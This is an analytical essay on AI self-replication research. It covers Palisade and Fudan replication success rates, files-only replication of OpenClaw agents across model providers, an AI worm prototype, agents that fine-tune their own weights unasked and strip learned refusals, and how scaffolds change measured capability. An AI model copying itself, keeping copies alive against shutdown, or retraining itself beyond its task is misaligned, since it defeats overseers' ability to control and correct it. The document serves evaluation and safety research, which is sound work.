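Critics responded within a day or so. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records his objections and similar ones from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register.

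Kurtzer is right about self-replication, at least by Fudan's definition. He is nearly right about hacking, since the devices had no protections to break. The charge that the set-up was engineered to succeed is less convincing. The researchers did make the task easy, but every other open-weight model they tried still failed, so the set-up distinguished GLM-5.2 from weaker models. Whether GLM-5.2 showed "agency" depends on what the word means. It carried out a long sequence of steps without help, but the researchers had given it the goal.

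Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, objected that the network was a simulation with deliberately open ports and that the capable model ran on separate servers. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes his post and adds, fairly, that the alarming version of the story combines two unconnected experiments. One showed that cheap hardware can run a mid-sized model slowly, and the other that a huge model can spread a small one. The forecast depends on a single model that can run on cheap hardware and also do the spreading, and no open-weight model in the study could do both.

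Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies worms and botnets (networks of hijacked devices), calls the self-replication framing "somewhat of a misnomer" in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* One of his reasons is that the model has to be split across devices. A conventional worm puts a complete copy of itself on every machine it infects. No single TV box would hold a full copy of Gemma, so a group of 15 boxes would have to replicate together. Bailey still expects self-replicating models to arrive, as does Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models. Canal would have guessed the summer of 2027.

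Tom's Hardware makes the same central objection as Shwartz-Ziv and adds one about speed. Zhou and Freeman considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices. At 15 devices per copy, such a fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined computing power of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting that many devices would take some 6,300 years of agents' working time, even at 28 hours per device.

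The total of 6,300 years is correct but misleading, because the copies would work at the same time. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, which would take 50 to 106 days if each took as long as Gemma's estimated set-up, 71 to 150 hours. This assumes that every attempt succeeds, that setting up all 15 boxes takes no longer than one set-up, and that nobody removes any copies. The real time would be longer, perhaps much longer, but the 6,300 years is not an obstacle in itself. The point about computing power is stronger, because two million hijacked devices would provide only forty GPUs' worth. Tom's Hardware also notes that moving such large files between them would be easy to detect.

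Removing copies could turn a worm's growth into decline. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that after the Mirai botnet of 2016, internet providers that quarantined infected customers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days. In that time, a population that doubled every 71 hours would grow about 27-fold, and one that doubled every 150 hours would grow about fivefold. If 92% of the copies then disappeared, the faster population would still be about twice its original size, while the slower one would have shrunk to less than half. These rough figures overstate the worm's growth, because cleaning one machine could disable a copy that needs all 15 of its machines.

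In their own post, the researchers had already conceded most of the facts that the critics raised. In remarks on X the same day, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), Freeman calls the prospect "kind of sci-fi" and predicts that replicators are coming regardless, but he doesn't defend the design. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "self-replicate" and about how much a trend line can add to an experiment that hasn't yet succeeded with a small model.

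### What happens after the first copy

When one model installs a different model, the parent's skill affects only the first step, and every later step depends on how well the new model installs itself.

In Palisade's tests, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B in 81% of its compliant runs, and Qwen3.5-122B installed itself in 19%. If those rates held, a chain started by Opus would reach a second machine about 15% of the time (0.81 × 0.19) and a third about 3% of the time. If Opus could copy itself at the 81% rate, those figures would be 66% and 53%.

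These figures are for one attempt per machine. A replica that can keep trying needs about five attempts on average to succeed at a 19% success rate, and between one and two at 81%. The number of copies grows as long as each copy produces more than one new copy, on average, before someone disables it. A low success rate could therefore slow the spread without stopping it, though each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice.

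It is less clear whether the success rate falls with each generation when a model copies itself. Qwen3.5-122B's rate went from 19% to 9% and then 6%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and third generations less than one time in twenty, but it could easily explain the drop from 9% to 6%.

The weights were the same in every round, so something else must have caused the decline, perhaps the machine that an agent leaves behind. In the first round, 64% of runs gained full control of the target, but only about 40% of those found the model files they were meant to copy. An agent in a later round starts on a machine that another agent set up, where the files may be in less obvious places. But the targets also changed between rounds, which could account for the whole decline. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a fresh original with a replica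 against the same target.

In most of these later rounds, Palisade's software also helped by launching each new agent. In a variant where the agents had to launch their successors themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. Both models could therefore do it, but there were too few runs to show how much the extra step reduced their success rates.

Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B set up inference repeatedly, with each instance reading notes left by its predecessors. The success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, though Volný's Czech report, *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, gives the final rate as a range from 61% to 84%. The test covered only the set-up of inference, so it doesn't show that a whole chain of replication would improve in the same way. The instances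 all had the same weights, so the improvement most likely came from the notes, which take up almost no space in the payload.

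## Replication by copying the agent's files without the model

Some agents could replicate by copying only text, like the notes that Qwen3.5-9B's instances left for one another. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that appeared in November 2025, runs on an ordinary computer or a rented server and sends its prompts to whichever model the operator chooses. OpenClaw agents differ mainly in a folder of text files, about 50 kilobytes in size. An agent could copy that folder to a second server, install OpenClaw there from its public source code, and keep calling the same provider's model without copying the weights.

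### What the agent copies

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight files in an OpenClaw agent's folder. SOUL.md sets out the agent's values, limits and tone, AGENTS.md its operating rules, and HEARTBEAT.md what it does each time a timer starts it. Others cover its tools, user and memory. According to Bau Lab's guide *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent reads SOUL.md at the start of every session. The default SOUL.md describes the files to the agent with the words "They're how you persist." That is a fair description of the software, since the weights don't change between sessions, but it isn't evidence that an agent would try to copy the files unasked.

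The March 2026 essay on personality self-replicators gives a deliberately harmless example. Alice sets up an OpenClaw agent, names it BobClaw, and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, which rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw from the public repository, copies over its SOUL.md and other files, and starts the new agent. Alice now has two agents with the same personality and roughly the same goals.

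The example is hypothetical, but each step is routine for a current model. Alice supplied the instruction, the login and the money. The new agent also needs an account with a model provider and would presumably use hers.

The essay assumes 1 megabyte for the text, in case the agent has built up a long history, and 1 terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. Over a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the text would take less than a second to send and the weights about nine days. Even the 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's experiments would take about 26 hours.

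The new machine also needs no GPU, because the provider runs the model. This removes the steps that stopped many of Palisade's agents. GPT-5 usually took over the target but never got an inference server running. It might well have completed a files-only version of the task in most runs, although nobody tried this.

Getting a server and an account with a model provider is probably harder than copying the files. The essay mentions free hosting services, payment details a user has left within reach, and money the agent earns itself, but it acknowledges that many attempts by agents to earn money fail. One reader objected that agents often fail the checks websites use to block bots, so they would struggle to open accounts. AISI's results are some evidence against this, because the leading models of 2025 did better at obtaining money and computing power than at replicating onto a new machine.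 But the tasks were simplified, and a real provider can tighten its checks when it notices abuse.

### Whether this is self-replication

By Fudan's definition, copying the agent's files without the model is not self-replication, because a copy that calls a provider's model stops working when the provider cuts it off. The usual reply is that the agent can change providers. Wilson and colleagues ran the same OpenClaw files on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba by changing only one setting, the choice of model. The agent therefore still needs a provider, but any provider with a good enough model will do.

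The strength of this reply depends on how many such models exist. In March 2026 the essay's author thought that only a few companies had models that could run a long task unaided, and that those companies could therefore do a lot to stop such agents. Open-weight models have since become more capable. Later that year, Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.2 both completed long sequences of replication steps. An agent that ran an open-weight model on a machine it controlled would need no outside provider, and if it also copied the model, that would be ordinary weight replication.

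The mathematician John von Neumann's account of self-reproducing machines helps to describe what the files-only agent does and doesn't reproduce. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) draws on this account, starting from the fact that a language model normally cannot read its own weights. In von Neumann's account, such a machine needs a description of itself. It follows the description to build its offspring, and also copies the description into the offspring so that the offspring can do the same.

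The files of an OpenClaw agent fit the second use exactly, since the agent copies them without reading them. They fit the first use only in part. A model reads them and produces the agent's behaviour, but they contain no description of that model. The agent therefore reproduces its description but not the model that interprets it, which somebody else has to supply.

The two kinds of copying also differ in whether the copies can change. *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that copying a weights file gives self-replication but not Darwinian evolution, because the copy is perfect. Text files are easy to edit, and some agents have permission to edit their own SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues denied their agents that permission, and they cite a documented case in which an agent's personality drifted and it became hostile. If an altered agent then copied its files, the copy would inherit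 the alteration.

The essay's author expects that agents whose files make them better at spreading would become more common, within the limits of the models they call. This could happen in principle, but only if many copies survive long enough to make more. The author accepted in the comments that many lineages die out, and estimated a less than 20% chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026, excluding scams that people start.

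Readers also disagreed about the name. One argued that an OpenClaw agent is a "scaffolded system", made up of code, memory, prompts and a persona, and that "personality" sounds too much like "persona", which usually means a character produced by a prompt together with particular weights. The author replied that "scaffolded system" normally includes the model, but the new term was meant to convey that the model doesn't have to move. Most of the scaffold doesn't have to move either, because anyone can download it.

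"Scaffolded system" is a better name for what is running, but it is misleading as a name for the payload, which is only the agent's files. "Personality" is too narrow a name for the payload, because the folder can also hold memories, operating rules and a to-do list, which probably affect what the copy does next more than tone does.

### What stays the same when the model changes

If an agent can switch models and still count as the same agent, something other than the weights must carry over. Wilson and colleagues provide some evidence on what the files contribute. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each, on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. One agent had the default settings, four had a different SOUL.md, four had a different model, and four had a different AGENTS.md.

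Changing SOUL.md while keeping Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model moved the average length of a post or comment from 9 words to 261. With the default SOUL.md, the four swapped-in models averaged between 96 words (GPT-5.4) and 216 (Claude Opus 4.7). The model also affected how many of the site's communities the agents took part in, which was five or six for Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 Plus and one for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

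The files clearly have a large effect, but the experiment doesn't fairly compare it with the model's effect, because the SOUL.md files described very different characters and the 9-word agent had instructions to speak rarely. Each condition also had only one agent, so the experiment can't show how much two identical agents would have differed.

No one put the same distinctive SOUL.md on two models either, which would directly test whether a personality persists when the model changes. Wilson and colleagues propose such a design for future work.

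An agent would lose skill if it switched to a weaker model. Judging by Palisade's results, an agent that moved its files from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 would keep its memories and goals but lose most of its ability to install a model on another machine. It might also become more or less willing to try, since models differ in how often they refuse.

In September 2026 the AI security lab Irregular reported on agents that changed their own model in a different way, by retraining it. In the experiment in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, one open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application had to translate plain requests into a query language that the researchers had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

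The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent could edit the application, but it also had the weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. It traced the problem to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model, and installed the result for both the application and future instances of itself.

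Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and weights, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Since nobody asked for retraining, this is closer to a test of propensity than most replication evaluations. But the request left the method open, and fine-tuning is an ordinary way to fix a model that gives wrong answers.

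The coding agent's scaffold, access and role stayed the same, while its weights changed. The agent replaced a model in place and made no additional copy of itself, so this wasn't replication. As with a switch of provider, the rest of the agent system continues around a different model. But retraining also puts new material into the weights, where nobody would find it by reading the agent's files.

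Irregular showed that a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the source, and that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Every service and agent that used the shared model received these changes.

### Moving a persona to other weights

*The Artificial Self*, a paper from March 2026, argues that the boundary of an AI's identity can coherently be drawn around one running instance, the model, or a persona, meaning a character that a model can take on. The same group tested whether a persona could direct its own transfer to other weights.

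Researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations so that the model readily adopted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed the persona about what a successor should preserve, turned the answers into a specification, and wrote the user's side of 50 new conversations, while the persona wrote the replies. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on these conversations, and then did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, a very different model.

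In the recognition test, the original persona had to pick its own reply from each of 50 pairs, in which the other reply came from a copy. It was right 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval around 58% runs from about 44% to 71%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

The copies in those comparisons also had the persona's prompt. When the new GPT-4o lacked the prompt, the original picked correctly 98% of the time. Ordinary GPT-4o with the prompt and no fine-tuning passed for the original more often than either copy, with the judge choosing its reply in 39 of 50 pairs. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the prompt, which is text that anyone could copy.

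Another test measured changes in the weights by having each model rate seven descriptions of its own identity from −2 to +2, without the persona's prompt. Ordinary GPT-4o rated the awakened description 1.08 points below the average of the other six, while the new GPT-4o rated it 1.38 points above. In Llama, the description went only from 0.25 points above the average to 0.42. The persona seems to have moved into the new GPT-4o's weights, but there is little sign that it moved into Llama's.

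The persona also depended on a more capable helper model, permission to fine-tune, and a procedure designed by researchers, and no agent copied itself to another machine.

The table compares these cases with weight replication.

| Case | Files or prompt | Scaffold | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight replication | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Files-only replication | Copied | Installed from public source | Stay with the provider |
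| Switch of provider | Unchanged | Unchanged | A different model's |
| Retraining by the agent | Unchanged | Unchanged | Altered and put back into service |
| Persona transfer | Prompt reused | None needed | Another model's, after fine-tuning |

### What a test would have to measure

Palisade's milestones would record a files-only copy as a failure. Air and colleagues track whether the agent finds the model's weights, copies them to the target and gets the installed model to answer. An agent that installed OpenClaw on the target and connected it to a model provider would miss the milestones for weights, even if the new agent worked. The milestones suit a study of weight replication, but a score of zero on them doesn't show that an agent can't spread.

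AISI's RepliBench covered this case in 2025, before the essay did, under the label "API only". A former AISI employee who worked on the benchmark pointed this out in the comments, and the essay's author added a note crediting RepliBench. AISI had analysed the case internally, but the former employee did not manage to get much discussion of it into the published paper.

RepliBench scores weight exfiltration separately, so an evaluator interested in API agents could leave those tasks out. An average over all the tasks would probably understate what such an agent can do, because it includes tasks the agent doesn't need to do.

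The essay's author proposes testing a complete agent, such as OpenClaw with a leading model, on several points:

- whether it can build a hosting service that is hard to shut down;
- whether, given such a service, it can open an account, pay for it and get itself running there;
- whether it can keep itself running for, say, a week;
- whether it can and does go on to make more copies;
- how often it tries to do these things, across a range of personalities.

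Testing the hosting separately makes sense because a person might build it. A project called Moltbunker already advertised a network where agents could run and replicate without central gatekeepers, though the essay's author thought it was probably a cryptocurrency scam. The length of the test also matters, because a copy with a 5% chance of failing each day would last a week about 70% of the time but a month only about 21% of the time.

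The list doesn't directly measure what each copy depends on. BobClaw's copy would keep running if BobClaw stopped, but it would fail if Alice closed her accounts. Experimenters could test for such dependencies by switching off the original agent, cancelling the credentials it started with, or blocking its first model provider, each in a separate run, and checking whether the copy keeps running. If it keeps running without the original, that shows only that it is a separate process. A copy that keeps running in all three tests would be much harder to control, even though it has no weights of its own.

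Researchers would also need to check what the copy has kept, which a greeting like the one Fudan used can't show. A better test would be to give the original and the copy the same unfinished task, see whether the copy continues from the point recorded in the files, and then repeat this after changing the model.

Researchers would need to measure propensity separately for each combination of files and model. One reader who used an OpenClaw agent for research found that it rarely acted without asking permission, and attributed this mainly to the model's training. With the same files, an open-weight model trained not to refuse could act without asking at a very different rate.

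## What the scaffold contributes, and how to separate it from the model

Palisade measured the effect of the model by running Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold. To measure the effect of the scaffold, researchers would have to run the same model in several scaffolds. No replication study appears to have published such a comparison for the whole process, but three studies give some idea of where a scaffold helps or hinders.

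### Fudan's planning prompts

Before Fudan's 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues got 11 models to replicate. They note that even the best of the models they tested ranked well below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on many public leaderboards, and they suspect that the companies' evaluations had drawn out too little of what the models could do. They also complain that neither company described its scaffold in enough detail for anyone to check.

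The Fudan group published its scaffold in full. It differed from the companies' scaffolds mainly in having prompts that made the model think in five set parts and plan three steps ahead.

The logs contain a lot of planning. In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B started with a three-item plan whose last item was little more than an intention to copy itself into the new container. By the fifteenth of its 32 steps, the plan included starting the inference server with "the correct script", and after two more rounds of exploration it named the script. The researchers drew the plans from successful runs as trees of tasks and subtasks, which had 30.5 items on average.

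The logs don't show that the prompts caused this planning, because the group didn't run the same models without them. Comparing Fudan's results with the companies' doesn't show this either, because the tasks were different. OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's involved an account on Google's cloud, while Fudan's agents received a login for a simple local service. The charge against the companies is plausible but unproven. Fudan could have tested it with little extra work by giving a few of its 32 models a plainer prompt.

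Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, used almost the same five-part prompt to test 21 models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They kept the scaffold "minimal and uniform" so that differences in behaviour would come from the models. Holding the scaffold constant is a sound way to compare models, but it can't show what the scaffold adds. Together the two studies tested dozens of models with essentially one prompt design.

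### The handover in Palisade's tests

In Palisade's tests, a Qwen agent took over the target and then started a second agent, with an empty history, to set up the replica. Air and colleagues divided the work because a long run can fill up the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The Claude and GPT models had enough context to do the whole job in one session.

The extra step gave the agents another way to fail, as these counts for the three Qwen models that produced replicas show:

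| Model | Full control of target | Second agent started | Model files found | Replica responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 27 | 27 | 16 |

Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15, losing more runs at this step than at any other. Qwen3.6-35B lost 15 of its 25 runs at the same step, but Qwen3.6-27B, which ran in the same scaffold as the 35B model, lost only one of 28. The loss at this step therefore depends on the combination of model and scaffold.

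If every takeover had led to a second agent, and the additional agents had done as well as the ones that started, Qwen3.5-122B would have succeeded in about 38% of its compliant runs instead of 19%. Qwen3.6-35B would have risen from 13% to about 32%, and Qwen3.6-27B from 33% to about 35%. Most of the gap between the two smaller models would have disappeared.

These estimates are probably too generous, because a run that failed at the handover may already have been going badly. The figure for the 35B model also comes from only ten second agents. It would be easy to test this directly by having the scaffold start the second agent itself as soon as the first one reported that it had control.

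Removing the second agent might make things worse, since a single Qwen agent could run out of context before it finished. Air and colleagues report that even with two agents, failures after the handover usually came from a full context or a slow file transfer "rather than capability limits". But whether the context fills up depends on both the model's context limit and how much text the scaffold keeps, so a full context is a capability limit of the agent system, even if better software could remove it without changing the weights.

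Air and colleagues call the scaffold a "capability multiplier" and expect better scaffolds to raise success rates. They didn't tune for particular models, so there is probably room for improvement. Their experiments can't measure how much the scaffold contributes, because they ran each of the ten models in only one of three scaffolds.

### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, who put most of their effort into the scaffold. The model is an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. On average, the worm took over 23.1 machines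 per run and started a replica on 20.4 of them, or 88%.

The scaffold mainly supplied technical information that a small model's weights tend to lack and ready-made tools for installing a copy. The researchers added these tools because the model kept making errors when it tried to set up the software by itself. With the tools, the model mostly had to handle cases where the standard procedure failed.

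Guan and colleagues don't give a success rate for the same model without the installation tools, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The 88% figure also leaves out the difficult step of starting an inference server for the new replica, because all the agents in the main runs shared a pool of GPUs to save hardware. In a separate test that included this step, 68.8% of 32 attempts succeeded.

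Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B, which also ran on one GPU but had no purpose-built tools, completed the job in 57% of the runs in which it gained control. The 95% intervals are about 51% to 82% for the worm and 39% to 73% for Qwen. Because these intervals overlap so much and the models and machines differed in many ways, the comparison provides almost no evidence about how much the purpose-built tools helped.

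Guan and colleagues conclude that the scaffold's design limits current systems more than the model's raw capability does. Testing one model in one scaffold can't establish that. Their failure data partly suggest the opposite, since only 44% of individual takeover attempts succeeded and most of the failures came from faulty code that the model had written. A better model would presumably have written better code. Their other conclusion, that evaluators must always test a language model through a scaffold, is much easier to accept.

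A scaffold can also do so much of the task that the result stops depending on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Agents built on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

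The researchers then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Eight models now scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were necessary because the old scoring program had given invented records the same marks as correct ones.

*The Double Measurement Confound* proposes crediting a score to a model only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure. If the scaffold makes some of them, the evaluators should either let the model make them or label the score as system performance. By this standard, the worm's 88% is system performance. The result is just as worrying, since a defender would face the whole system.

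### The missing crossed experiment

In a crossed experiment, every model runs in every scaffold. The 2023 study at ARC Evals had three models and three scaffolds but tested only four of the nine combinations, and on separate tasks. SOCK lets an evaluator give the agent either an unrestricted command line or specialised tools for each task. Testing eight models with both options would have made 16 combinations, but Raizada and colleagues published one result per model.

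Researchers could start with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, which tied in Palisade's tests, and run each in both its own scaffold and the other's, keeping everything else the same. Air and colleagues say that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and that the two GPUs for their largest Qwen model cost $5 to $8 an hour. Fifty runs of each of the four combinations would therefore cost at most a few thousand dollars in GPU time, plus the fees for GPT-5.4.

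Until someone does this, the best guide to the size of scaffold effects is research on other agent tasks.

### Scaffold effects on other tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it began.

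Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. On the easier tasks, the gap was only 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest Claude model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two. Chance alone tends to produce a gap between the best and worst of three results, because that difference can never be negative. Even so, the scaffold clearly mattered, and its effect varied between models.

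In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences. They ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates in any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and most of these differences could have been due to chance. One likely reason for the small differences is that all three scaffolds were working products with nearly the same system prompt, whereas Starace's scaffolds organised the work in quite different ways.

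Token use differed far more than the success rate. One scaffold used about 28,000 tokens for each task that Qwen 3.6 Plus solved, and another used more than 1.1 million. A developer with a large budget might not care, but a replicating agent often works with a short context and a time limit, so using 40 times as many tokens could make it fail where it would otherwise succeed.

Specialised scaffolds have produced some of the largest effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested models both in scaffolds written for a particular benchmark and in a general one. On a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), includes this comparison and argues that on long tasks the choice of scaffold often matters more than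 the choice between leading models.

They restrict the argument to models of similar ability, which matters for replication because Fudan's largest models had about 70 times as many parameters as its smallest, and no scaffold is likely to make up for that difference. Many of their examples also come from public leaderboards and company reports, where people tend to publish the scaffold changes that worked.

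Starace cites two other studies with more reassuring results. Ndzomga compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of agents stable. Gringras ran six leading models in four configurations on safety benchmarks and found small effects when the question format stayed the same.

Replication is a long task with many chances for error, and many of Palisade's runs failed at the handover or because the agent's context filled up. The scaffold's effect on replication is therefore probably nearer the large end of this range, at least for models with short contexts, but this is a guess.

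### Dividing the credit

A simple model of a crossed experiment splits each success rate into four parts:

success = average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's own average lies above or below the average across all combinations of model and scaffold, and the scaffold effect is the same measure for a scaffold. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular scaffold than the overall average and these two effects predict.

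Take two invented models and two scaffolds:

| | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Average | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The overall average is 25%. Model B's average is 20 points higher and the better scaffold's is 15 points higher, so without an interaction, Model B would score 60% in the better scaffold. It scores 70%, and the extra 10 points are the interaction.

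B outscores A by 20 points in the plain scaffold and by 60 in the better one. An evaluator who used only one scaffold would have reported one of these figures as the difference between the models. Likewise, the better scaffold raises A's score by 10 points and B's by 50.

The whole rise from 0% (A in the plain scaffold) to 70% (B in the better one) can be divided between the model and the scaffold. Changing the model first adds 20 percentage points, and then changing the scaffold adds 50. In the opposite order, the scaffold adds 10 and the model 60. Averaging over both orders gives the model 40 points and the scaffold 30. In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value.

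The 40 and 30 add up to the right total, but splitting the joint effect this way is a convention. An operator who already has model B and wants to know how much a better scaffold would add needs the 50, because the 30 would understate the effect.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If model A's true success rate in the plain scaffold were 1% and ten trials had happened to produce no successes, the better scaffold would multiply A's odds of success by 11 and B's by about 9. On the odds scale, the scaffold helps both models about equally, so the interaction almost disappears. Statisticians often prefer odds because adding percentage points can give impossible values. In this example, it gives a success rate of −10% for A in the plain scaffold.

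Small samples make it harder to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The better scaffold helps B 40 points more than it helps A. With ten runs per combination, the number Fudan used for each model, the margin of error on that difference would be about 42 points, so the experiment couldn't establish an interaction. With 50 runs per combination, the margin would be about 19 points.

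### Whether models keep their ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well a ranking of models survives a change of scaffold. Most of their data came from the nine benchmarks of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, resembles the statistics that show whether two examiners rank students in the same order:

ρ = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *I* + *E*/*n*)

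Each capital letter is a variance, which measures how much scores spread out for a given reason. *M* comes from consistent differences between models, *T* from some models being better at some tasks, and *I* from the interaction between models and scaffolds. *E* is the remaining variation, and *n* is the number of tasks. A value near 1 means that two scaffolds would rank the models in nearly the same order, while a value near 0 means that one scaffold's ranking does little to predict another's.

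Across the benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852. With a very large number of tasks, the formula reduces to *M*/(*M* + *I*). A value of 0.852 would then mean that consistent differences between models have nearly six times the variance of the interaction, and 0.151 would mean roughly the reverse. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are rough, but they vary too much for any general rule about scaffolds to fit every task.

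Adding tasks can't fix a low value, because it shrinks *T*/*n* and *E*/*n* but leaves *I* unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimate that if a benchmark kept the same few scaffolds, even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of its model ranking by no more than about 0.1. To learn more about the models themselves, evaluators would have to test them in more scaffolds.

The formula doesn't include the scaffold effect. A scaffold that raised every model's success rate equally would leave the ranking unchanged, and reliability could still be close to 1. The measure is therefore useful for deciding which of two models is better at replicating, but much less useful for deciding whether either is dangerous. In the invented example, B beats A in both scaffolds, but B's success rate is 20% in one and 70% in the other.

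### Capability as the best result over all scaffolds

If someone had tested model B only in the plain scaffold, they might have concluded that it could replicate 20% of the time. But anyone with the better scaffold would get 70% from the same weights. For questions about risk, it makes more sense to define a model's capability as its highest success rate over all the scaffolds available to the people who might use it:

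capability of a model = maximum over scaffolds of its success rate

On this definition, A's capability is at least 10% and B's at least 70%. Someone may still find a better scaffold for either model, so a measured maximum is always a lower bound on capability.

Under this definition, one genuine success shows that the combination can replicate, and therefore that the model can do so in at least one scaffold, but not how reliably. A failure is evidence only about the combination that failed.

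GPT-5 produced no working replica in 47 compliant runs in Palisade's scaffold. With a true success rate of 6.2%, it would still have failed all 47 about one time in twenty, so the result is consistent with a rate of up to about 6% in that scaffold. It doesn't measure the rate in any other scaffold. GPT-5's runs all ended before an inference server had started, and a scaffold with ready-made installation tools, like the Toronto group's, might have let it start one.

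Failure in several good scaffolds would be more informative than failure in one, if the evaluators made a serious effort with each. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a coding benchmark with little effort to draw out its ability and 62.2% with more.

Taking a maximum also favours lucky results. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30% in each of ten scaffolds, and an evaluator runs it ten times in each. The highest of the ten measured success rates would be about 53% on average. The evaluator can correct for this by measuring the top-scoring scaffold again with new runs.

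A harder problem is which scaffolds to allow. An ordinary computer worm replicates without a language model, so if the scaffold could contain a complete worm, every model would have a capability close to 100%, even one that contributed nothing. The condition from *The Double Measurement Confound* solves this for claims about the model by excluding scaffolds that make the decisions the test is supposed to measure. It is unclear whether the condition excludes scaffolds like the Toronto group's, which do the routine part of the installation and leave the exceptions to the model.

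The set of available scaffolds also grows over time, so a model's measured capability can rise with no change to its weights.

### What to report

An evaluator could report the result for the model, for the model and scaffold together, or for the best pair found, and each of these measures something different.

Developers train and release models, so they want a result for the model alone, but the evidence for such a result is often weak. In the study by Hardy and colleagues, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark, while the reliability of rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. Using one scaffold for every model, as Palisade did for the three Claude models, gives a fair comparison, but only within that scaffold.

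The pair of model and scaffold is the safest thing to report because it is what the experimenters ran. Vats and Golev recommend reporting it for coding agents, along with the tokens and time each pair uses. But a result for one pair doesn't answer the question most people will ask about a new model. A developer could truthfully report that its model had failed in a poor scaffold, and readers might take this as reassurance about the model.

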